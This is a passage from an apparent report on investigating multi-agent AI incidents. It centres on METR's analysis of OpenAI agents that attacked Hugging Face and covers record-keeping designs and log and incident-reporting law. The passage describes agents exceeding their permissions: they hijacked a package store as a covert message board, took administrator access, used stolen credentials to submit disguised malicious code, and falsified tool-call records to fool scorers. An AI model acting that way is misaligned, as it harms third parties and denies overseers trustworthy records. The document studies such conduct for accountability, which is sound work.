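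Unlike the messages between Alder, Birch and Cedar, a message on the board could have any number of readers, and the entry did not show who they were. Only an agent's own transcript showed what it had read, so if the transcript was missing, an investigator could not see the influence. An investigator who looked only for messages sent directly from one agent to another would have missed almost everything. Cheriton and Skeen warned of a similar problem in their example of two programs that share a database.

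METR could also use the transcripts to judge whether a message had influenced a later action, by reading what an agent wrote after seeing the message and checking whether it changed course. For each important reading of a message, an AI model scored how much the agent changed what it was doing, from 1 to 5. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments from one coordinating agent, directly or through others. These judgments are less certain than the order of events, because they depend on the agents' written reasoning and on an AI model's interpretation of it.

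The agents chose their own names, and nothing stopped one from using another's. On July 13, an agent posted under the wrong name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The transcripts were better evidence of who wrote what, because they recorded the agents writing the messages.

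Container resets made this harder. Sometimes a running agent's computing environment returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory and the matching part of its transcript. The messages it had written in the meantime stayed on the board. In one transcript, the agent notes in its reasoning that it found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Those messages were the only remaining evidence of the erased period.

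### Sampling messages to find missing transcripts

Tracing also let METR measure how much was missing from the records. If a message is on the board but no transcript shows it being written, a transcript is incomplete or absent. This is a version of the test for a consistent cut.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six of the 15. It then drew a sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

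METR had offered to publish on that basis if it could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI instead invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected them by a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models between July 7 and 13 whose transcript contained the board's location. The simpler rule gave whoever made the selection less influence over what METR saw.

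METR repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts with another 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent in the set, or to a script that one of those agents had left running, but did not find the exact action. In some of these six cases, the transcript had ended too early or a reset had erased the relevant part.

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than this evidence alone supports, because if the true share were exactly 95%, a random sample of 100 messages would still have at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. The transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity because of the resets and early endings.

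The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the percentages. METR did not learn until its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records. An account based on the first 285 transcripts could have been accurate about the agents it described and still missed this fact, one of the most important for anyone relying on the evidence.

One weakness of the test, which matters more in a dispute between companies, is that the transcripts and the message board both came from OpenAI. A company that wanted to hide an agent could remove its transcript along with its messages, and the sample would show no gap. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it attested that the transcripts were unredacted. But investigators could have run a test that OpenAI could not influence, by drawing a random sample from Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions and looking for each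 one in the transcripts. METR does not report such a test.

### Entries that were false from the start

Agents falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. A tool-call record is normally good evidence that an agent ran a particular command and received a particular result, but in these transcripts an investigator can't rely on one without other evidence to support it.

The tamper-evident logs described earlier would not have helped, because these entries were already false when the system recorded them. The best check is a record from the receiving end, such as the log of the server that the command reached. Hugging Face had such logs for part of the attack.

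All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no case in which an agent used them to hide something larger. It acknowledges that skillful falsification would be hard to detect, and that its automated search missed at least one agent known to have falsified entries. METR argues that if agents had gone much further, it would probably have seen some attempts of intermediate skill. The argument is reasonable but depends on those attempts having left traces. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling an automated scorer, not people, which is also reassuring, though an investigator who trusts a false entry is still misled.

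OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR reports that false results appear in the transcripts it received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use other logs, but OpenAI does not explain the difference in its report. The two reports were published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

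### A wiped message store and a late copy

The agents had used an earlier message board before July 6. After heavy traffic brought Artifactory down on July 4, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and the staff replaced the whole installation.

Accounts differ on what happened to the old messages. METR reports that OpenAI said the change wiped the stored data and erased every message. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also reports that OpenAI deleted the messages, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. But OpenAI's own report describes taking the old installation offline and preserving its storage.

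These accounts may be compatible, since the new installation could have started empty while OpenAI kept the old storage elsewhere. In that case, the early messages might still be recoverable. Either way, METR saw no board activity from June 26 to July 6, and only one transcript from before the replacement. It had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident happened between those dates.

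Agents could have altered the later board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had again gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR found agents trying to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded, and it considers major changes unlikely. It couldn't rule them out because it had no transcripts from July 19, when the agents' access was greatest. The risk may have begun earlier, since OpenAI says a key that gave agents administrator access was stolen on July 13. If OpenAI had regularly sent a hash of the board to someone outside the company, investigators could have checked whether the later copy still contained the same messages.

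Some communication never reached this board. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through Artifactory, and METR's limited evidence is consistent with this estimate. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and in Hugging Face datasets. METR thinks these channels carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding its storage. OpenAI also locked away the research model, so METR could not run it again to see how it behaved in similar situations.

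### AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of this output.

The checks found serious errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the action. METR warns that its anecdotes may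 describe the agents too charitably, or make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another company's model, though that model's analysis could still be wrong. Future investigations would be safer if a model from a different developer repeated the most important searches and people checked a random sample of the results.

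### Limits set by the company under investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions covered, among other things, which models took part, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, the extent of the security breach or attacks on unrelated targets. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems on July 19. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters.

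OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed figures such as the number of container resets and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, but they can see where many of the cuts are.

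OpenAI's report also omits the prompt the agents received, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The report contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's technical timeline, and quotes only one of the messages the agents left for one another.

Critics argue that METR's investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI decides whether METR gets access to the next incident and supplied the free computing credits. They say the company therefore gets the good publicity of an outside inquiry without full scrutiny. Some of them praise the investigators' work and blame only the restrictions.

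METR addresses much of this in its report. It took no payment and accepted the credits under its usual policy. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

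The critics are right about the incentives, and METR's admission supports them. Those incentives are a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and omissions, but a weaker reason to doubt its specific findings, many of which embarrass OpenAI. METR also published the result of its first completeness test, which showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the data OpenAI had initially supplied. Investigations by public authorities and standing access for outside evaluators, which a later section covers, would address the incentives more directly.

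### What OpenAI found in its older logs

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier training and test runs and found that the behavior had begun months before the attack.

April 20 is the earliest date in 2026 on which OpenAI has confirmed that agents wrote a file to Artifactory. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking for a file it needed, and other agents soon found such notes and began to reply. On May 26 agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. The same day, other agents reached Hugging Face by a different route and used credentials they had found online to create repositories there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of more serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on.

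Transluce's search of public records, described in the previous section, found signs of agent activity from March. OpenAI's August report also doesn't mention the attempts on government websites, which the company later acknowledged being involved in. Because the report is about Hugging Face, the omission doesn't show whether OpenAI had already found those attempts.

OpenAI also had warnings at the time. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The staff on duty advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI believes the monitoring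 system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

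## Recorders and signed receipts proposed for agents in 2026

Tamper-evident logs protect the entries a company has made, but they don't help if the company never makes an entry or removes one before anyone outside has a hash that covers it. Several designs from 2026 try to address this kind of selective logging by agent operators.

In the example, Cedar can delete its record of the hold's arrival (c2), renumber the rest of its log and sign it again. The log will then pass every integrity check.

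But Alder has the confirmation that Cedar actually sent, with Cedar's signature and the vector (3,3,4). The 3 in Birch's position means that Cedar knew of Birch's third event, the sending of the hold. The 3 in Alder's position means that the payment instruction was the last message Cedar had received from Alder, and Alder knew of only two events at Birch when it sent that instruction. Cedar therefore could not have learned of the hold through Alder and must have received the hold itself.

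Alder's copy proves that Cedar had the hold before sending the confirmation, but not that Cedar had it before paying. Cedar can therefore still restore the hold and put it after the payment.

A company that also controls what goes into its messages may leave no contradiction. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that nobody can confirm from such a company's own log that its agent followed the rules. The proof compares a history in which the agent took only the logged actions with one in which it also took a forbidden action that the company left out. The log is the same in both, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict on both. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes are also the same, so they can't reveal the omission.

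In an invented case from the same paper, an agent's signed log lists three emails to outsiders, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The extra email shows that something is wrong, but a person using the same account could have sent it. One well-documented exception can disprove a claim that an agent always followed a rule, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any exception.

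Zhao also cites an experiment from another preprint, *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

### A receipt signed by the recipient

Birch needs evidence signed by Cedar before the payment. PeerReview's acknowledgments already commit a recipient to a message's position in the recipient's log. Suppose Cedar returns such a signed receipt, listing the hold as entry 2 and including the current tree head, and a witness countersigns that tree head before the payment. Cedar then cannot delete the hold or move it after the payment without contradicting its own signature.

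If investigators compare the witness's clock with the bank's to establish that the hold was logged before the payment, any offset between the clocks becomes a new problem. Cedar can avoid relying on the clocks by attaching the countersigned tree head to the payment order it sends to the bank. The bank then has a tree head for a log of two entries, and Birch has a receipt showing that the hold is the second entry. Together, the tree head and the receipt show that the hold was in Cedar's log when Cedar ordered the payment.

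This would delay Cedar's payment by one second. Messages in the example take one second, so a tree head sent at 11 would reach the witness at 12, and the countersignature would return at 13, whereas Cedar paid at 12. The receipt would still not show that the model had read the hold.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol for signed receipts. The service that an agent calls signs a record of the call and encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it. The service then submits the encrypted record to a public log, and witnesses countersign the log's tree heads. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed token that authorizes the agent, so a compromised agent can't substitute another key.

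On a laptop, making a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log, so the times exclude the delay of submitting a receipt to a real log.

Sello's receipts don't contain a position in the recipient's own log. Birch would have to rely on the time the public log added the receipt, which Cedar couldn't backdate. But Sello lets a service submit its receipts in the background after it answers the call, so a receipt logged after the payment wouldn't show that the hold arrived after the payment.

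It can also be difficult to find all of an agent's receipts. If a log holds twenty receipts for an agent and returns only ten, each of the ten still passes every check. Receipts may be missing because the operator is hiding them, its search index doesn't cover them, or they are in a different log. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, using several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. None of these would reveal an action that involved no participating service.

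### If Cedar refuses to sign

Cedar has little reason to sign a receipt that might be used against it. Figuera concedes that services have no inherent incentive to issue receipts and puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero.

Even if Cedar had agreed to issue receipts, it could decide case by case whether to send one. If Birch sends the hold first, Cedar can read it and then withhold the receipt. If Cedar signs first, it acknowledges a message it hasn't seen. Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem, in which each side should get what it wants only if the other does too. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties can't guarantee this without a third party that both trust.

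A third party could keep the hold and release it to Cedar only in return for a signature. In 1997, N. Asokan and colleagues proposed an arrangement in which the third party steps in only when one side stops cooperating. Cedar could still refuse to collect the hold. The third party could then certify when the hold became available to Cedar, as a post office can for a registered letter, but not that Cedar read it.

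When a receipt is missing, Birch knows within seconds that something may be wrong, although, as in PeerReview, the missing receipt doesn't prove that Cedar had the hold. Birch can then warn Alder or the bank while the payment might still be stopped, which is probably more useful than better evidence afterwards.

### HANSARD: recording outside the agents' reach

Sardianos and colleagues assume that the agents under suspicion produce the record and that part of the logging system may be helping them. HANSARD, their August 2026 design, therefore moves recording away from the agents. It has five capture points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegation. The capture points are not agents, so text that passes through can't give them instructions. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware.

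Each capture point numbers the entries on each channel and links them in a hash chain. If someone removes entry 17, the gap shows as soon as entry 18 arrives. Each company continuously publishes its tree heads but discloses the entries, with inclusion proofs, only under legal process. Cedar could keep its prices and customers' details private without being able to rewrite them later.

This numbering would not reveal the missing hold, because Birch sent Cedar nothing after it. An investigator would have to compare Cedar's entries with those of Birch's own capture point, and Cedar could still blame the network. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one company's records can't guard against a dishonest recorder, and that comparing records between companies can at best reveal a contradiction. If Birch's software sent a short numbered message every second, Cedar would have to record the gap or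 claim that the whole connection had failed.

Agents may also use channels without capture points. Before starting its agents, an operator publishes a signed profile that lists the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't record. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. But the profile can't list a channel that nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a store of software packages and used it as a message board. HANSARD might still have recorded their messages there as tool calls, provided the agents hadn't also taken over the capture points.

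HANSARD limits what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the records | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | Protected records from one capture point, with proofs of integrity and completeness | A description of what the records contain, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1 plus a replay test with a stated margin of error | A claim that something caused the harm |
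| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent capture points in different companies' systems | A claim that names the person or organization behind an agent |

Preparation limits the tier a finding can reach. Without protected capture, every finding is E0, however good the investigation. This seems too strict, because it would put METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion, with its tested timestamps and sampled messages, on the same level as a guess. The rule for E3 makes sense if Cedar's log clears Cedar. But outside confirmation is less necessary if the log shows the hold before the payment, because companies rarely forge evidence against themselves.

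Nobody has built HANSARD. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and leave open whether companies could afford to run five capture points at normal volumes.

### Agent Flight Recorder and the blockchain

*Agent Flight Recorder*, from September 2026, describes a working prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. For each action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had used, the version of the agent's code, and any agent that had delegated the task. If Cedar filled in the sources honestly, an investigator could see whether the hold was in the model's input when the agent paid.

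The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid logging it. Without that reasoning, METR would have lacked its best evidence of the agents' motives in the Hugging Face case.

Each record contains a hash of the previous one. After every 100 records, the recorder builds a Merkle tree, combines its root with the previous result, and writes the new hash to a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers so that no single party can change its past entries. The table gives the overhead of each record, measured on a simulated workload of 10,000 actions.

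| | Plain logging | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 1% | 31 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The slowest records are those that complete a batch and trigger the signing of a blockchain transaction. Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with a model call.

Blockchain fees for 100,000 actions would be about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The paper measured the computation but assumed the prices. At one action per second, a batch covers 100 seconds, during which someone who controls the machine can rewrite records undetected. Batches of ten actions would cut this to ten seconds and raise the fee on the cheaper network to about $23. Cedar's four events took four seconds, so they could easily fall into one batch, but Cedar would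 have to change them almost immediately, long before Birch complained.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain by itself revealed every alteration and deletion except those of the final entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. The Merkle trees revealed those as well. Only the blockchain revealed a second version of the history, because both versions are internally consistent and only one matches the published hashes. These results follow fairly directly from how hashes work, so the tests are better evidence of the code's quality than of how well it would withstand a clever attacker.

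A public log with witnesses can also expose double histories, but the companies have to agree on a log in advance. Agents that meet for the first time may have no such agreement, and the blockchain gives them a record that neither side controls. Cedar would still have to announce which blockchain account it uses; otherwise it could keep two accounts and later choose between them. Because the blockchain contains only hashes, it can't replace records that Cedar has lost or withheld.

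The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If Cedar's software never passes the hold to the recorder, the published hashes will still match the incomplete log.

### Gateways and registered statements

An operator can make it much harder to leave some actions out of the record by letting an agent act only through a component that records what it does. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a gateway between a model and its tools. Aegis checks each tool call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and makes a signed, hash-chained record. In the tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks the testers had prepared, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

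If every route to the bank ran through such a gateway, Cedar's agent couldn't pay without leaving a record. But the hold is an incoming message that needs no permission, so it might never pass through a gateway for outgoing calls.

A gateway also has to record the right details. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a log's format lacks a field that a rule depends on, the log cannot show whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many entries it has. If Cedar's format has no place for pending holds, nobody can check from the log whether its agent ever paid despite a hold. A scan in the same paper, less directly related to records, found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

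In the IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), a separate service keeps the log instead of the agent's operator. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, generalize Certificate Transparency to any signed statement. A company signs a statement and submits it to the transparency service, which checks the signature and its own published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a proof of registration. The statement can be encrypted or consist only of a hash. Birkholz and colleagues call the proof a "receipt", but the transparency service issues it, so it would show that Cedar had registered a statement, not that Cedar had received a message.

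The standard was written with software supply chains in mind, and two drafts from 2026 adapt it to agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) has operators number their records from zero and requires anyone checking them to reject a set with a gap or a missing beginning. Both are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

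Toraman acknowledges that the records alone can't show whether a company has cut off the end of its log. Detecting this requires a separately signed statement of the latest entry, which the company may also withhold. Toraman also warns in the draft that "Sequence orders a chain; timestamps do not", because the signer chooses the timestamps. If Cedar had never recorded the hold, it would have given the next number to the payment, leaving no gap in the sequence.

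The table judges these designs by the four ways in which records mislead:

| Design | Clock offset | Alteration | Omission | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's signed receipt | Gives the message's place in the recipient's log | Exposes it | Exposes a deleted message if the recipient signed | Exposes it if parties compare tree heads or use witnesses |
| HANSARD | Orders entries within a channel | Exposes it | Exposes gaps, except at the end of a channel or outside recorded channels | Exposes it if everyone sees the same published tree heads |
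| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Orders one company's records; the blockchain dates each batch | Exposes it after a batch is published | Exposes a missing batch, but not an action the recorder never received | Exposes it if the company has announced its account |
| Aegis gateway | Orders calls through the gateway | Exposes it once an outsider has a hash | Prevents it for calls that must use the gateway | No protection by itself |
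| SCITT with numbered records | Orders one company's records; the log gives a latest possible time | Exposes it after registration | Exposes later gaps, but not records never made | Exposes it if others monitor the log |

None of these designs appears to put vector clocks on messages between companies. Doing so would let investigators order far more of the events, and with three companies it would add only three numbers to each message.

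### Replay as evidence of causation

Even if good records show that Cedar received the hold before it paid, the hold may still have been in a queue when the model decided to pay. Investigators can test this by running Cedar's agent many times from just before the payment, with and without the hold in its input. If it pays in 95 of 100 runs without the hold and in 2 of 100 with it, payment is about 48 times as likely when the model hasn't seen the hold. That would be strong evidence that the hold was still in the queue, as long as the rerun agent behaved like the original.

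*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses reruns to find the step that caused a failure. The software keeps the agent's recorded actions before a chosen step, has the model redo that step, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the failure still occurs.

Redoing an early, irrelevant step also redoes every later step, including the one that mattered, so the early step seems important too. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, and then calls the refund tool. The tool call does the harm, but the replays identify the decision before it as the step that mattered.

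When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the software uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to a third. The scores totaled 0.909, compared with the exact answer of 0.91. The method has yet to pass a comparable test on real agent failures.

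A language model may also give different answers to the same input, even with its random word choice switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. A busy server processes requests in batches, and batch size can affect that order. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Operators that run their own models could do the same, though the models would run somewhat more slowly. An investigator usually can't do this with a vendor's model, and the vendor may also have changed or withdrawn it.

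Reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using only a fixed program and tools that failed at random, with no language model. They saved 24 states of the system and ran five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

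The saved states didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. After the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The final scores had all matched even before this fix, so comparing only the scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement with the original run reported by the developers of any replay method for agents, including Shah's.

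Investigators should therefore first rerun an agent with nothing changed and compare the result with the record. If the model's output varies between runs, they need to compare many runs because a single run may not match exactly. Replay also relies on the saved records being accurate. If Cedar has removed the hold from the saved input, the unchanged rerun may still match Cedar's log perfectly.

HANSARD's test for causation reruns the incident with an event or agent removed and measures how much less often the harm occurs. The test requires the operator to have saved the model version, settings, random seed and all tool responses before the incident. If a vendor's model may have changed, Sardianos and colleagues would withhold tier E2. METR couldn't rerun OpenAI's research model, so it could not have applied this test to the Hugging Face intrusion.

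Removing one agent at a time can miss the cause when another agent would have done the same thing. Suppose Cedar runs two payment agents, P and Q, and P pays a fraudulent invoice. With both running, every replay ends in the payment. Without P, Q makes the payment in 95% of replays, so removing P reduces the harm by only 0.05. Removing Q also reduces it by 0.05. Removing both reduces it by 1, because neither is there to pay.

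Judged one at a time, neither agent seems to have caused much. HANSARD's "synergy residual" compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.9

A residual near 1 means no single agent was decisive. If P instead had to approve each payment before Q could make it, removing either agent would prevent the harm, so each would have an effect of 1 and the residual would be (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1.

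The residual doesn't show which agent made the payment. To identify it, the test can fix the other agents' actions to what they did in the real run. Q did nothing in that run because P had already paid. With Q held to doing nothing, removing P always prevents the payment, so P counts as a cause. Shapley values, which HANSARD also reports, would assign half of the harm to Q, even though Q never acted.

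Sardianos and colleagues designed the residual to expose people who spread a harmful act across many agents so that no single agent looks responsible. The researchers haven't tested it on cases with known answers. A company that runs a second payment agent only as a backup would also score 0.9.

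## Who can obtain the records and compare them

Birch can't check Cedar's log or rerun Cedar's agent unless Cedar hands over its records, and Cedar may have no legal duty to keep any. As of December 2026, some AI companies in Europe and California had to report serious incidents, but the EU's main requirements to keep logs had not yet taken effect.

### Duties to log, keep and report

The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, under the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article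 26*.

These logging duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. By October only one of the planned standards had appeared, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes in its latest update.

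| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| Keep logs for six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |
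| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Report critical safety incidents (California's SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | January 1, 2026 |

Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* seems to explain the conflict. It postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Until those rules apply, there is probably nothing to report under Article 73.

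Once the duty applies, a provider will have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires it to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule protects some evidence but doesn't cover the victim's machines, such as the servers that Hugging Face rebuilt in July.

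*Article 55* already requires companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which both companies have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

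SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The July intrusion caused no known injuries, so it could qualify only under the deception criterion, and whether it does is open to legal dispute.

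An incident report also contains much less detail than a log, since it is the company's own summary for an authority. SB 53 exempts the report from California's public records law, so another company harmed in the same incident might never see it.

### Rules that stop at one company

Alder, Birch and Cedar would probably have none of these duties, even in 2028. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary purchasing. The European Commission says in its published answers that agents are not a separate category under the law, so being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. When the Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to have no obligations.

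If the deployer of a high-risk agent identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It doesn't have to tell the company whose agent was also involved. Sardianos and colleagues argue that these duties assume one operator controlling its own logs, not agents from several organizations.

Financial rules come closer to covering a chain of companies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to secure rights for themselves and their regulators to inspect and audit the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. If Cedar were a licensed payment company, a regulator could use those rights to inspect its cloud host and perhaps its model vendor, but not Birch, which supplies nothing to Cedar.

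### One repository for everyone

With a central repository, every company sends its records to one database soon after making them, as US brokers and exchanges do for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Software could then match the sender's record of each message with the recipient's. If Birch reported the hold and Cedar did not report receiving it, the mismatch would appear within a day or so, probably before either company had consulted a lawyer. The regulator could examine the records without asking permission and check whether Cedar had also failed to report other sellers' holds.

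Obtaining and comparing the records depends on a regulator with authority over every participant. Stock trading has one because brokers need a license. But AI agents can belong to companies in any industry and country, or to private individuals. A company could also leave out of its records anything that no one else would report, such as the moment its model read a message.

The database would also be an attractive target, because it would hold all the companies' logs in one place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's warning that agents' logs need their own protection because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls.

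A central register of agents would be easier to set up. Bengio and colleagues report that a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a platform where people can look up who developed an agent, how it runs and whether it has passed compliance checks. Investigators could use the register to find out whom to ask about an agent's actions, though it wouldn't record the actions themselves.

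### Separate logs that a court can open

HANSARD combines published tree heads with legal process, which would let a court open only the relevant part of a company's log and keep the rest private. If Birch sued Cedar a month after the payment, the court could order Cedar to produce its entries for those fifteen seconds, with inclusion proofs. Birch could then check them against the tree head that Cedar published on the day of the payment.

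US federal courts already have most of the powers this requires. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena outsiders such as a model vendor. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve its records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable. This penalty gives Cedar a reason not to delete the hold after Birch complains, but it doesn't help if Cedar had already erased the log on its normal schedule or never made the entry.

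Claimants in Europe have fewer rights to evidence. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. New product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, let a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. Only individuals can claim under them, so they wouldn't help Birch.

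Legal process is slow, and someone needs the money and a reason to start it. The claimant also needs to know whom to sue, and for four days in July, Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI.

### Investigators inside the company

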